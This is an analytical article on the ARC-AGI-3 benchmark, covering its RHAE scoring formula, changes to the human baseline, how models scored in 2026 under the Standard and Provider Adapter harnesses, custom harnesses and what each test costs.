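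If San Francisco's participants do learn such games faster than most people, the baseline is stricter than a worldwide one would be. An agent that matches it has also matched the typical person, which would be a reason to take a high AI score more seriously. Weak incentives to save moves would be a reason to take it less seriously, since an agent might beat people's action counts partly because those people had little reason to be careful. A study could measure the size of this incentive effect by paying one group for each solved game and another for solving games in few moves. It could use the same 25 public games with people who had never seen them.

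## How scores are computed against human players

ARC-AGI-3 gives an agent a single percentage score based on how its action counts compare with those of the people who played in San Francisco. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game and is at least as efficient overall as the human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median action count among the players who completed it.

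### From one level to the whole benchmark

The calculation starts with a single level. Let h be the human baseline for that level and a the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The ratio h/a is 1 if the two counts are equal, and ½ if the agent took twice as many actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares this ratio and caps the result at 1.15, which gives the level score S:

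S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.

The count a includes actions taken only to learn how the game works, and it doesn't reset when the agent restarts a level. *Tycho* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs to model each game, explains that restarting also counts as one action. An agent therefore can't explore a level, restart, and have only its clean run counted.

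The table shows what the squaring does.

| Agent's actions compared with the baseline | Ratio alone | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 200% | 115% (the cap) |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 times as many | 77% | 59% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 25% |
| Three times as many | 33% | 11% |
| Five times as many | 20% | 4% |

A game's score is an average of its level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so the easy early levels count for little. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so a lucky win on level 1 contributes at most about 5% of the full score, while the last level accounts for 29%.

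The game score also can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, the game score E is:

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

In a game with five levels, an agent might match the baseline on levels 1 and 3, take twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and fail level 5.

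| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.5 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The four completed levels carry 10 of the 15 points of weight, so this agent's score is limited to 66.7%, which does not affect it here. The limit would lower the score of an agent that played the first four levels much faster than people and then failed. Four level scores of 1.15 would give 11.5/15, or 76.7%, which the limit would reduce to 66.7%. *Witness* (2026), a collection of puzzle games that uses the same scoring, explains that the limit is meant to let a fast level make up for a slow one but never for an unsolved one.

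The benchmark's total is the plain average of the game scores. A game with ten levels counts no more than a game with six.

The foundation compares people and agents level by level because levels differ so much in length. In VC33, one of the public games, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used the total number of actions in the whole game, five wasted actions on level 6 would count as much as all the agent's actions on level 1.

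### The printed formula and the scoring code

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could earn up to 1.15², or 132.25%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and the ARC Prize changelog for 14 April 2026 also describes a 115% cap on the level score.

Researchers who worked with the scoring program describe the same order as the worked example above. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another agent for the benchmark, squares the ratio before capping it and says the official scorecards use this method. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the official scorer the same way. The printed formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

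The difference matters only for agents that use fewer actions than the baseline. Under the actual rule, an agent earns the full bonus of 15 points once it uses about 7% fewer. Under the printed formula, it would need 13% fewer to earn the full bonus, which would be 32 points and could offset a much worse result on another level.

### Why the ratio is squared

RHAE comes from a measure used in robot navigation, Success weighted by Path Length, which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. A robot that reaches its destination scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, and one that doesn't arrive scores zero. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* described the same two concerns, whether the agent reached its goal and how efficiently. The foundation was still experimenting with charts of levels completed against actions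 used at the time.

The foundation uses people's first attempts as the reference. The shortest route would be unfair because newcomers to an unfamiliar game have to use some actions to learn the rules. The foundation also keeps an estimate of the fewest actions someone who already understands the game would need. Comparing this estimate with the fewest actions any first-time player needed on each level shows roughly how many extra actions exploration required.

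The foundation added the squaring itself. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get half credit, which the foundation considers too generous for such inefficient play. The foundation also wants to give little credit for brute force, or trying nearly everything until something works.

That is a reason for some penalty, but it doesn't justify squaring in particular, and squaring can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose two levels have equal weight. One agent matches the baseline on the first level and takes four times as many actions on the second. Another takes 1.5 times as many on both. The second agent wins by 66.7% to 62.5% with plain ratios, but the first wins by 53.1% to 44.4% with squared ratios. Squaring therefore favours agents that play very well on some levels over agents that play fairly well on all of them.

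Squaring also magnifies errors in the human baseline. If a baseline is 20% too high, a level score below the cap is 44% too high. Since some baselines depend on very few players, a single level's score can be much too high or too low.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent can lose points either by taking extra actions or by failing to complete levels. If an agent plays the first three levels of a six-level game at the human baseline and never completes the fourth, it scores 28.6%. An agent that completes all six levels with 1.87 times the baseline number of actions gets the same score. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the number of completed levels as well as the score.

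The score is also capped at 100%, so an agent that needs half as many actions as people on every level scores the same as one that exactly matches them. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness, also reports the total number of actions so that readers can compare runs with the same RHAE. *Witness* reports scores without a cap.

### Stopping at five times the baseline

Running a leading model on the full benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. If the baseline is 10, the agent gets 50 actions. An agent that completes the level with its very last action earns:

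(10/50)² = 4%

An agent that needed even longer would have earned less than that, and the foundation therefore considers the effect on scores negligible. (Its own example of the squaring, an agent that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and scores 1%, couldn't happen in an official test.)

This argument holds for the level itself but not always for the whole game. Levels unlock in order, so an agent that has to stop on level 2 of a five-level game also never plays levels 3 to 5, which carry 12 of the 15 points of weight. An agent that learns slowly at first but would have played well later could lose far more than 4%. Letting a few stopped runs continue would be an easy but expensive way to check how often this happens.

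### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the foundation set each level's baseline at the second-fewest actions any first-time player had needed and capped the level score at 100%. On 14 April it loosened the baseline to the median player's action count and raised the cap to 115%.

The ARC Prize Foundation gave two reasons, based on the nearly one million scorecards that users had submitted for the public games. One was luck. In at least one level, a player has to make an early choice before the game gives enough information to make it well, and a wrong choice rules out the shortest solution. The second-best player had probably guessed right, so anyone who guessed wrong would lose points however well they reasoned afterwards.

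The other reason was that a player could beat the baseline easily on almost every level and still score below 100%. Suppose an agent plays the five-level game from the worked example and takes 9, 18, 27 and 36 actions on the first four levels, all below the baseline, then 59 on the last level, where the baseline is 50. With a cap of 100%, the game score is 90.6% because the four fast levels can't offset the slow one. With a cap of 115%, the extra credit from those four levels is enough to bring the score to 100%.

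An AI system no longer has to match or beat the median on every level to score 100%, although the foundation describes the score that way. In the example, an agent can be 18% slower than the baseline on the most heavily weighted level and still get full marks. To score 100% overall, it must get full marks in every game, because its score in one game cannot exceed 100% to offset a lower score in another.

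According to the foundation, the changes raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point, but the published scores of the leading models at the time don't fit that figure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April lists 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.50%, so none of the three rose by more than a quarter of a point. GPT-5.4's score fell, and an easier baseline can't lower a score, so something else must also have changed, such as the games or the runs.

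The foundation certainly changed the public set, releasing new versions of 15 games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* summed each game's human baselines before and after the change and found that the totals were about the same in only two of the 15. One of those was CN04, which had gone from five levels to six. Scores on the public games from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable.

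### The median of the people who finished

The new baseline covers only the people who completed the level, because someone who gave up has no action count to include. It can therefore differ from the performance of a typical participant. The foundation ranks those who finished from fewest actions to most and takes the middle player, or the one with more actions of the middle two if the number of players is even. With m players who finished, that is the player in position ⌊m/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, it is the third player when four or five finished.

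When only two or three players complete a level, the "median" is still the second-best run, as before April. This applies to the final levels of five public games and, in some of them, to earlier levels too. The table is derived from the foundation's list of the levels each player reached.

| Game | Levels that only two or three people completed | Share of the game's weight |
|---|---|---|
| SU15 | 5 to 9 (of 9) | 78% |
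| SP80 | 5 and 6 (of 6) | 52% |
| G50T | 6 and 7 (of 7) | 46% |
| KA59 | 7 (of 7) | 25% |
| BP35 | 9 (of 9) | 20% |

Together, these levels account for about 9% of the total weight in the 25 public games, so they don't determine the overall score. The share could be larger in the private games, which are harder for people.

The baseline can be far above a typical participant's performance, as it is in SU15. Of the 13 people who played it, only three got past level 4, and the baseline for each later level is the second-fastest of those three. The median participant completed three of the nine levels, which limits their score to 6/45, or 13%. An agent that matches the baseline on all nine levels scores 100%.

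Leaving out people who failed probably makes the baseline stricter, because those who get furthest tend to be better players. It may sometimes make the baseline more lenient, since it can exclude a quick player who loses patience while including a stubborn one who finishes after hundreds of aimless moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, but explains further down that the median covers only players who completed the level. The median tester never finished some of those levels, so the announcement's wording understates the model's lead.

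### How the choice of reference decides the verdict

A made-up level shows how much the score depends on this choice. Ten people try the level, and five complete it, in 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 actions. An agent completes it in 20 actions.

| Reference | Human action count | Agent's level score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest person | 12 | 36% |
| Second-fastest person (ARC-AGI-3 until April 2026) | 15 | 56% |
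| Median of those who finished (ARC-AGI-3 since then) | 20 | 100% |
| Average of those who finished | 27.4 | 115% |

The agent's play is the same in every row, but it is well short of human level when measured against the first two references and comfortably ahead when measured against the last. If the five people who failed were also counted and ranked behind everyone who finished, the slower of the two middle testers would be someone who never finished, so any agent that completed the level would beat them.

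*Witness* uses the average number of actions over successful plays by members of its own team who hadn't seen the rules. One very slow player, such as the person who needed 60 actions here, can raise an average a lot, so it usually gives agents an easier target than the median. But people who build puzzle games are probably better at them than the public, which makes the target harder.

AI GameStore uses the median score of everyone who played, since its games give even poor players a numerical score. Of these benchmarks, its human reference score is the closest to a typical participant's.

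AutumnBench uses a much stricter human baseline, the 80th percentile of the 20 human scores on each problem. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile to allow for participants who made little effort.

Under this rule, if players can only pass or fail a problem, the 80th percentile is a full score when five of the 20 people succeed, even though three quarters of them failed. In one type of problem, players choose the hidden part of a picture from six options. If all 20 people guessed at random, there would be about a 23% chance that at least five would be right and the benchmark would record a perfect human score.

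Warrier and colleagues found that people outperformed all five AI models they tested and achieved nearly optimal scores. The human scores were nearly optimal partly because the scoring rule takes a high percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each model attempted each problem only once. Using a high percentile excludes careless attempts, which are a real problem in online studies, but it also excludes honest failures. Reporting the median as well would show how much of the gap between people and models depends on the choice of percentile.

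### The best students and the average student in Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench*, which lets players repeat each text game for five or ten rounds, scores students and AI agents on the same scale. A score of 100 stands for a fixed reference result in each game, usually the best possible one or an estimate of it, so an agent's score is not a percentage of human performance. The five hardest games count three times as much as the others. The benchmark reports several human baselines side by side.

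The table shows the average of players' best rounds and the average over all rounds. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses made for programming agents.

| Player | Best round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Three best students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
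| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails the best student in each game by about four points, but it beats the average of the top three by one point and scores nearly twice as much as the average student. Of the 11 models tested with OpenCode, only GPT-5 Mini did worse than the average student. *Learn2Play Bench* emphasises that the best people outperform the best agents, but the same data also supports the conclusion that almost every model outperforms a typical student.

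The comparison with the best students also favours people. The researchers took the highest score among 21 to 30 students separately for each game, so the 84.3 figure can combine the records of up to 20 different people. An agent's result is the average of its best rounds in three independent trials. The agents would have scored higher if the researchers had kept only the best of the three trials.

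Over all rounds, both Claude models beat even the best students by about eight points. The students picked for the table had the best single round, but they started low and improved quickly, while the agents were more consistent. Whether people or agents are ahead therefore depends on whether one compares their best results or how well they play while still learning.

### The dispute at the launch of ARC-AGI-3

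ARC-AGI-3's scoring drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Critics objected that squaring made moderately slow play look like near-total failure, since an agent that needs 13 actions where a person needs 10 scores only 59%. They also argued that the second-best of ten people is an elite baseline, so an AI system could play as well as most people and still score low. They objected to the foundation presenting "100%" for humans beside less than 1% for AI, because the two numbers measure different things. The Decoder also warned that the human and AI scores weren't on the same scale.

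Chollet replied to critics online that the metric was meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. He said it followed the path-length measure from robotics, which he described as fairly standard. That measure is a precedent for counting actions as well as successes, but not for squaring the ratio, since it uses the plain ratio.

Chollet answered the criticism that the human reference was elite by pointing out that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks compare models with people who have doctorates. He added that the second-best run was still far from the shortest possible one, and that most people in the discussion would do considerably better. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the foundation had recruited experts, but the critics mainly objected to the rank, since second place among ten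 ordinary people is still well above the middle. The foundation accepted part of the criticism three weeks after the launch, when it switched to the median.

The Decoder also reports Chollet's wider defence on X, where he argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve any new task independently. He added that ordinary people solve these games without instructions or tools, so AI systems shouldn't need special help either. This is an argument for testing models without custom software. It doesn't address the comparison of the two percentages, because knowing that some people can solve every game doesn't tell us how efficiently a typical person plays.

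The revised score separates weak agents poorly. Cutting actions from five times the human baseline to three times raises a level score by only 7 points, while cutting them from 1.5 times the baseline to the baseline raises it by 56. Some critics kept objecting after the change, and the forum writer momom2 argued that the score was nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best humans. That is an overstatement, because the reference is now a median and an agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions still gets a quarter of the marks.

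### What a typical participant would score

The third criticism would be much weaker if the foundation published an average human RHAE. It hasn't, and no participant has a complete score, because each person played only a few of the benchmark's games. *Tycho* also notes that the public recordings don't show which games were played by the same person.

We can still make a rough estimate by picking one recorded play of each public game at random and scoring it as if it came from an agent. The levels that players reached set an upper limit on the result. For example, someone who completed eight of BP35's nine levels can get at most 80% for that game.

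The foundation lists the levels reached in only the ten best plays of each game. The average limit over the 25 games is 59% if the remaining players completed nothing beyond the solves that the foundation reports, and 64% if they did as well as the list allows. The lower figure is probably closer, because *ARC-AGI-3* counts 1,614 completed levels in the public games and the known plays account for about 1,480 of them. That leaves an average of fewer than two levels for each remaining player.

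Slow play lowers the typical score further. By definition, about half of the people who complete a level use no more actions than the baseline, so they score between 100% and 115%. If the slower half typically need 1.5 times the baseline, they score 44%, and the average over everyone who completes a level is between 72% and 80%. Multiplying that by the limit of 59% to 64% gives a typical score between 42% and 51%. If the slower half need only 1.25 times the baseline, the typical score is between 48% and 58%.

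So a typical participant would probably score around half on the public games. The 1.5 figure is a guess, but differences of that size are plausible, since action counts on the first level of LS20 varied even more. Researchers could replace the guess with real data by running all 342 recordings through the official scorer. The average on the private games is likely to be lower.

This estimate falls within the 40% to 80% range that momom2 suggested, but unfinished levels alone limit the score to below 65%, which rules out the upper part of that range. At launch, another critic estimated about 27% by assuming that the median player solves 60% of the games and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. This was also reasonable for the stricter baseline in use at the time.

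In March 2026, a like-for-like comparison would have shown people scoring roughly 50%, or somewhat less under the original baseline, and the best models scoring less than 1%. The gap was still very large, though smaller than the published figures suggested. An agent can therefore outperform a typical participant with a score well below 100%.

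## How AI agents have scored, and under what conditions

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, and in November another model scored 100%. Models improved greatly in those eight months, but the test conditions also became more favourable. Since September, the ARC Prize Foundation has used two official conditions, which differ in what a model remembers from one move to the next. The same model's scores can differ by more than 40 points between them.

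### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on 25 March with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for four leading models, ranging from 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Around the start of June, ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 4.8 had set a record of 1.5%.

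Scores then rose quickly. The table lists the record holders up to September and some of the strongest models since. The figures from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
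| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

The list doesn't name the condition behind each score. The figures for both Astra models and for Gemini 4 Argon match their results in the more favourable condition, which ARC Prize introduced with GPT-6 Astra. The jump from 30% to almost 100% therefore reflects both a better model and a better memory. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like figures it gives are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an eightfold increase in less than two months.

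Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. In October an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can infer rules well from examples and still do very badly when it has to find them by playing. ARC-AGI-3 therefore still separates weak models from strong ones, but it is saturated in the more favourable condition, where it hardly separates the strongest models.

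The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, the news site Paktechstan reported when the foundation released its 2026 competition results on 4 December. The new test will contain tasks that require inventing an idea rather than applying a known one.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so its only record of earlier moves is the text the harness sends. A person who works out on move 5 that the white cross in LS20 turns the key will normally remember it on move 6, but a model can use that conclusion only if the harness includes it in the next request.

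In the **Standard harness**, a model's only record of its own thinking during a game is the notes it chooses to include in its replies. Its hidden reasoning, the private working before each reply, doesn't carry over. If the model concludes in private that the cross turns the key but replies only "up", it has to work that out again. The prompt in the launch paper told models, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models more explicitly to leave themselves notes.

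OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second limit in the official harness as it stood in July. The model could see a record of its past moves, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the model could see at most 42 complete boards. The human baseline for level 6 of the game DC22 is 578 actions, so a model playing that level would have lost most of the record of its moves.

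The **Provider Adapter harness** removes both limits by using memory features that the model's developer built for general use. It sends the hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, back to the model with each new request. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

OpenAI had tested these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol before the foundation adopted them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

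Sol's 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% don't show which model was better, because Sol was scored on the public games and Opus 5 on the harder semi-private ones. Some coverage still took Sol's score to mean that it had overtaken Opus 5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two figures. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to test Opus 5 at only one setting, which wasn't the highest.

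### Astra's scores and costs

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning the model does. The costs cover one run through the 55 semi-private games and are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
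| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter than it does at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, so the differences among the Provider Adapter scores are too small to support a ranking.

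Astra's score of 99.9% shows that it finished every level, unless some game has more than twenty levels. An agent that fails only the last level of a game with *n* levels loses 2/(*n* + 1) of that game's score. For a ten-level game, this is 18%, which would lower the average over 55 games by a third of a percentage point. Astra lost only about a tenth of a point in total.

In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model with its hidden reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into the hidden reasoning, which is lost after each move, and this loss could hurt the model more than the extra reasoning helps.

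Runs at higher effort also usually cost less. A model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request containing a long history, so the savings from fewer moves probably outweighed the cost of extra thinking. Memory also lowered costs. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster overall.

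The best run, by Astra, solved every game at a cost of about $342 per game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, but people solved only 42% of the public games they tried. Each human solution therefore cost the foundation about $35, including the bonus, which is about a tenth of the cost of each Astra solution. The gap is probably smaller on the semi-private games, where people are likely to fail more often.

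ARC Prize also makes a much more lopsided comparison, between the price of using Astra and the cost of the electricity a person's brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so its electricity for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The foundation considers this a closer equivalent to the cost of AI, but the comparison is unfair because Astra's price also covers computers, staff and possibly profit. It would be better to compare electricity with electricity, or the model's price with the person's fee.

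Reported scores also varied at Astra's launch. According to TNW, OpenAI gave 98.6% in its draft for journalists, which matches the result at maximum effort, and 99.99% in its published post, slightly higher than either of ARC Prize's own figures. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the foundation's table lists 62.7%. These differences don't affect the overall picture, but comparing headline figures requires checking the effort level as well as the harness.

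### Half as many actions as people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. The official score doesn't reflect most of this lead because each level's score is capped at 115%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system able to solve the games would need many more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. That is still true of programs that try everything, but leading models tend either to fail to figure out a game or to figure it out and then play about as efficiently as people.

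The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because only actions are counted, not thinking. The people at the testing centre also had no reason to limit their actions. An agent that thinks at length before each action will use fewer of them even if it is no better at learning.

Long private deliberation can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, though it may have done some thinking in its visible replies. It could reach that score only by finishing nearly all the levels with about as many actions as the human baseline or fewer. OpenAI says that models don't know how the benchmark scores them and can't see their score while playing, so Astra wasn't following an instruction to save moves.

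### Harnesses built for these games

Both official harnesses are general, meaning they weren't designed around the games. Many developers have built harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation tested some before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses using just three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, then tested them on the whole public set, the rest of which the researchers hadn't seen. One of these was the Duke harness, the code-running software that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35.

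*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses are "not a useful way to measure AGI progress", because success on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. These two results don't quite support that reasoning. The harness worked on the TR87 variant and failed on BP35, but neither game was among the three the researchers had. Unless they knew the TR87 variant from elsewhere, both games were new to them. This suggests that the harness suited some kinds of game and not others, so it still shouldn't be judged by one success.

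Later harnesses did better on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a blog post by Zeng, Wang and colleagues about their Schema harness, reports 98.98% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games in the official harness. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher result. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but that doesn't show how many actions the model took.

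Results like these don't show how much of the success comes from the model. The public games have been available since the launch, so a developer can see where a model gets stuck and add a tool for that problem. The foundation's competition gives better evidence, because it tests agents on games that no entrant has seen.

Competition agents run without internet access, so they can't call on the models that lead the official list. The ARC Prize Foundation awarded its first milestone prizes, worth $37,500, to the three best entries up to 30 June. All three used open models small enough to run on limited hardware:

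- The Duck, by the research company Tufa Labs, used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote and ran Python code. It could look at the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool for zooming in on one region.
- Reki's entry showed pictures of recent boards to Google's Gemma 4 and asked for the next one to four actions. It also had built-in rules for choosing where to click, which favoured small shapes in rare colours because these tend to be buttons.
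- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad's "forge" was a configurable version of the same approach. It could generate several possible actions and pick the best one.

The teams' experience suggests that a specialised harness does not always succeed because of its designer's cleverness. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to better models and the use of images. Murad's highest-scoring run had all the extra machinery switched off. Reki's rules for clicking, however, are the kind of human knowledge about the games that the foundation wants to keep out of its official scores.

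By the end of the competition, scores had risen far above the highest on the official list in June. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 main prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the contest. It ran a heavily compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tested its guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code, which it could consult after the earlier conversation was gone.

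Tufa Labs' result is slightly above the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness, even though Astra is a much stronger model. The two systems played different sets of private games, so the small difference in score means little. Still, it seems that good software can make up for much of a model's weakness. Preparation may also have helped. Frieder's team didn't train its model on the test games, but one of its selected entries switched after six hours to a version of the model trained further for this kind of play. The foundation would treat that as training for the benchmark and exclude the entry from the official list.

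### Whether memory belongs in a fair test

In March the foundation planned to publish official scores without any harness, so that the scores wouldn't reflect the intelligence of whoever adapted the software to the games. For example, a programmer who tells the agent to look for keys and doors is partly responsible for its success.

OpenAI objected that every test of a model needs a harness, since something has to decide which text the model receives. Discarding the model's reasoning after each move is also a design choice, and here it removed something the model relied on. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning.

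Chollet accepted much of this. He told critics that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers were acceptable. He called the resulting differences between companies' settings "a potential parity issue" but considered them tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and costs. His reply fits the launch paper's prediction that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products.

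Models may not have been tested on equal terms under the supposedly neutral arrangement either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked memory features the Claude interface already had. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from the difference in interfaces.

In the ARC Prize Foundation's latest results, Fable 5.2's entry on the official list is much higher than its Standard score. The listed score was probably obtained with the Provider Adapter, so the choice between the two appears to affect scores substantially.

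| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads by almost 11 points in the Standard harness but trails Astra with the Provider Adapter. Argon is nearly level with Fable in one condition and more than 30 points behind in the other. The Standard harness therefore also measures how well a model decides what to write down for itself. This skill is useful in an agent, and people can inspect the notes, unlike hidden reasoning. ARC Prize still believes a future general system should be able to solve the games this way.

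The Provider Adapter is the better condition for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco could remember their own reasoning and nobody tested whether they could manage with notes alone. The adapter's features contain no hints about the games, so the objection to specialised harnesses doesn't apply. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models on the same simple interface, as long as readers know that it also tests note-taking.

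However, a complete record may give an agent more than a person's memory, since no human participant could search a perfect recording of their own game. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the 2026 competition for papers with a harness that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

### What people and models bring to a game

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone offered a way to think about such differences in a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines. Firestone distinguished competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it shows under particular conditions. A machine can fail a task it is able to solve because the test presents the task badly or imposes a limit unrelated to that ability. Firestone proposed putting comparable limits on people and machines, or adapting the task so that each has a fair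 chance to show what it can do.

People and models play ARC-AGI-3 under conditions that differ in several ways:

| | People in San Francisco | Models, Standard | Models, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Coloured squares on a screen | The board as text | The board as text |
| Memory of their reasoning | Their own memory | Notes they choose to keep | Hidden reasoning, compressed when long |
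| Tools | None, not even a scratch pad | None supplied | None supplied |
| Limits | A prompt to finish after 20 minutes, a stop after 30 | Five times the human baseline in actions on each level | Five times the human baseline in actions on each level |
| Cost per game | About $13, plus $5 if solved | $475 (GPT-6 Astra, max) | $342 (GPT-6 Astra, high) |
| Earlier experience | Everyday life, perhaps video games, and earlier games in the session | Training data, perhaps including similar games | Training data, perhaps including similar games |

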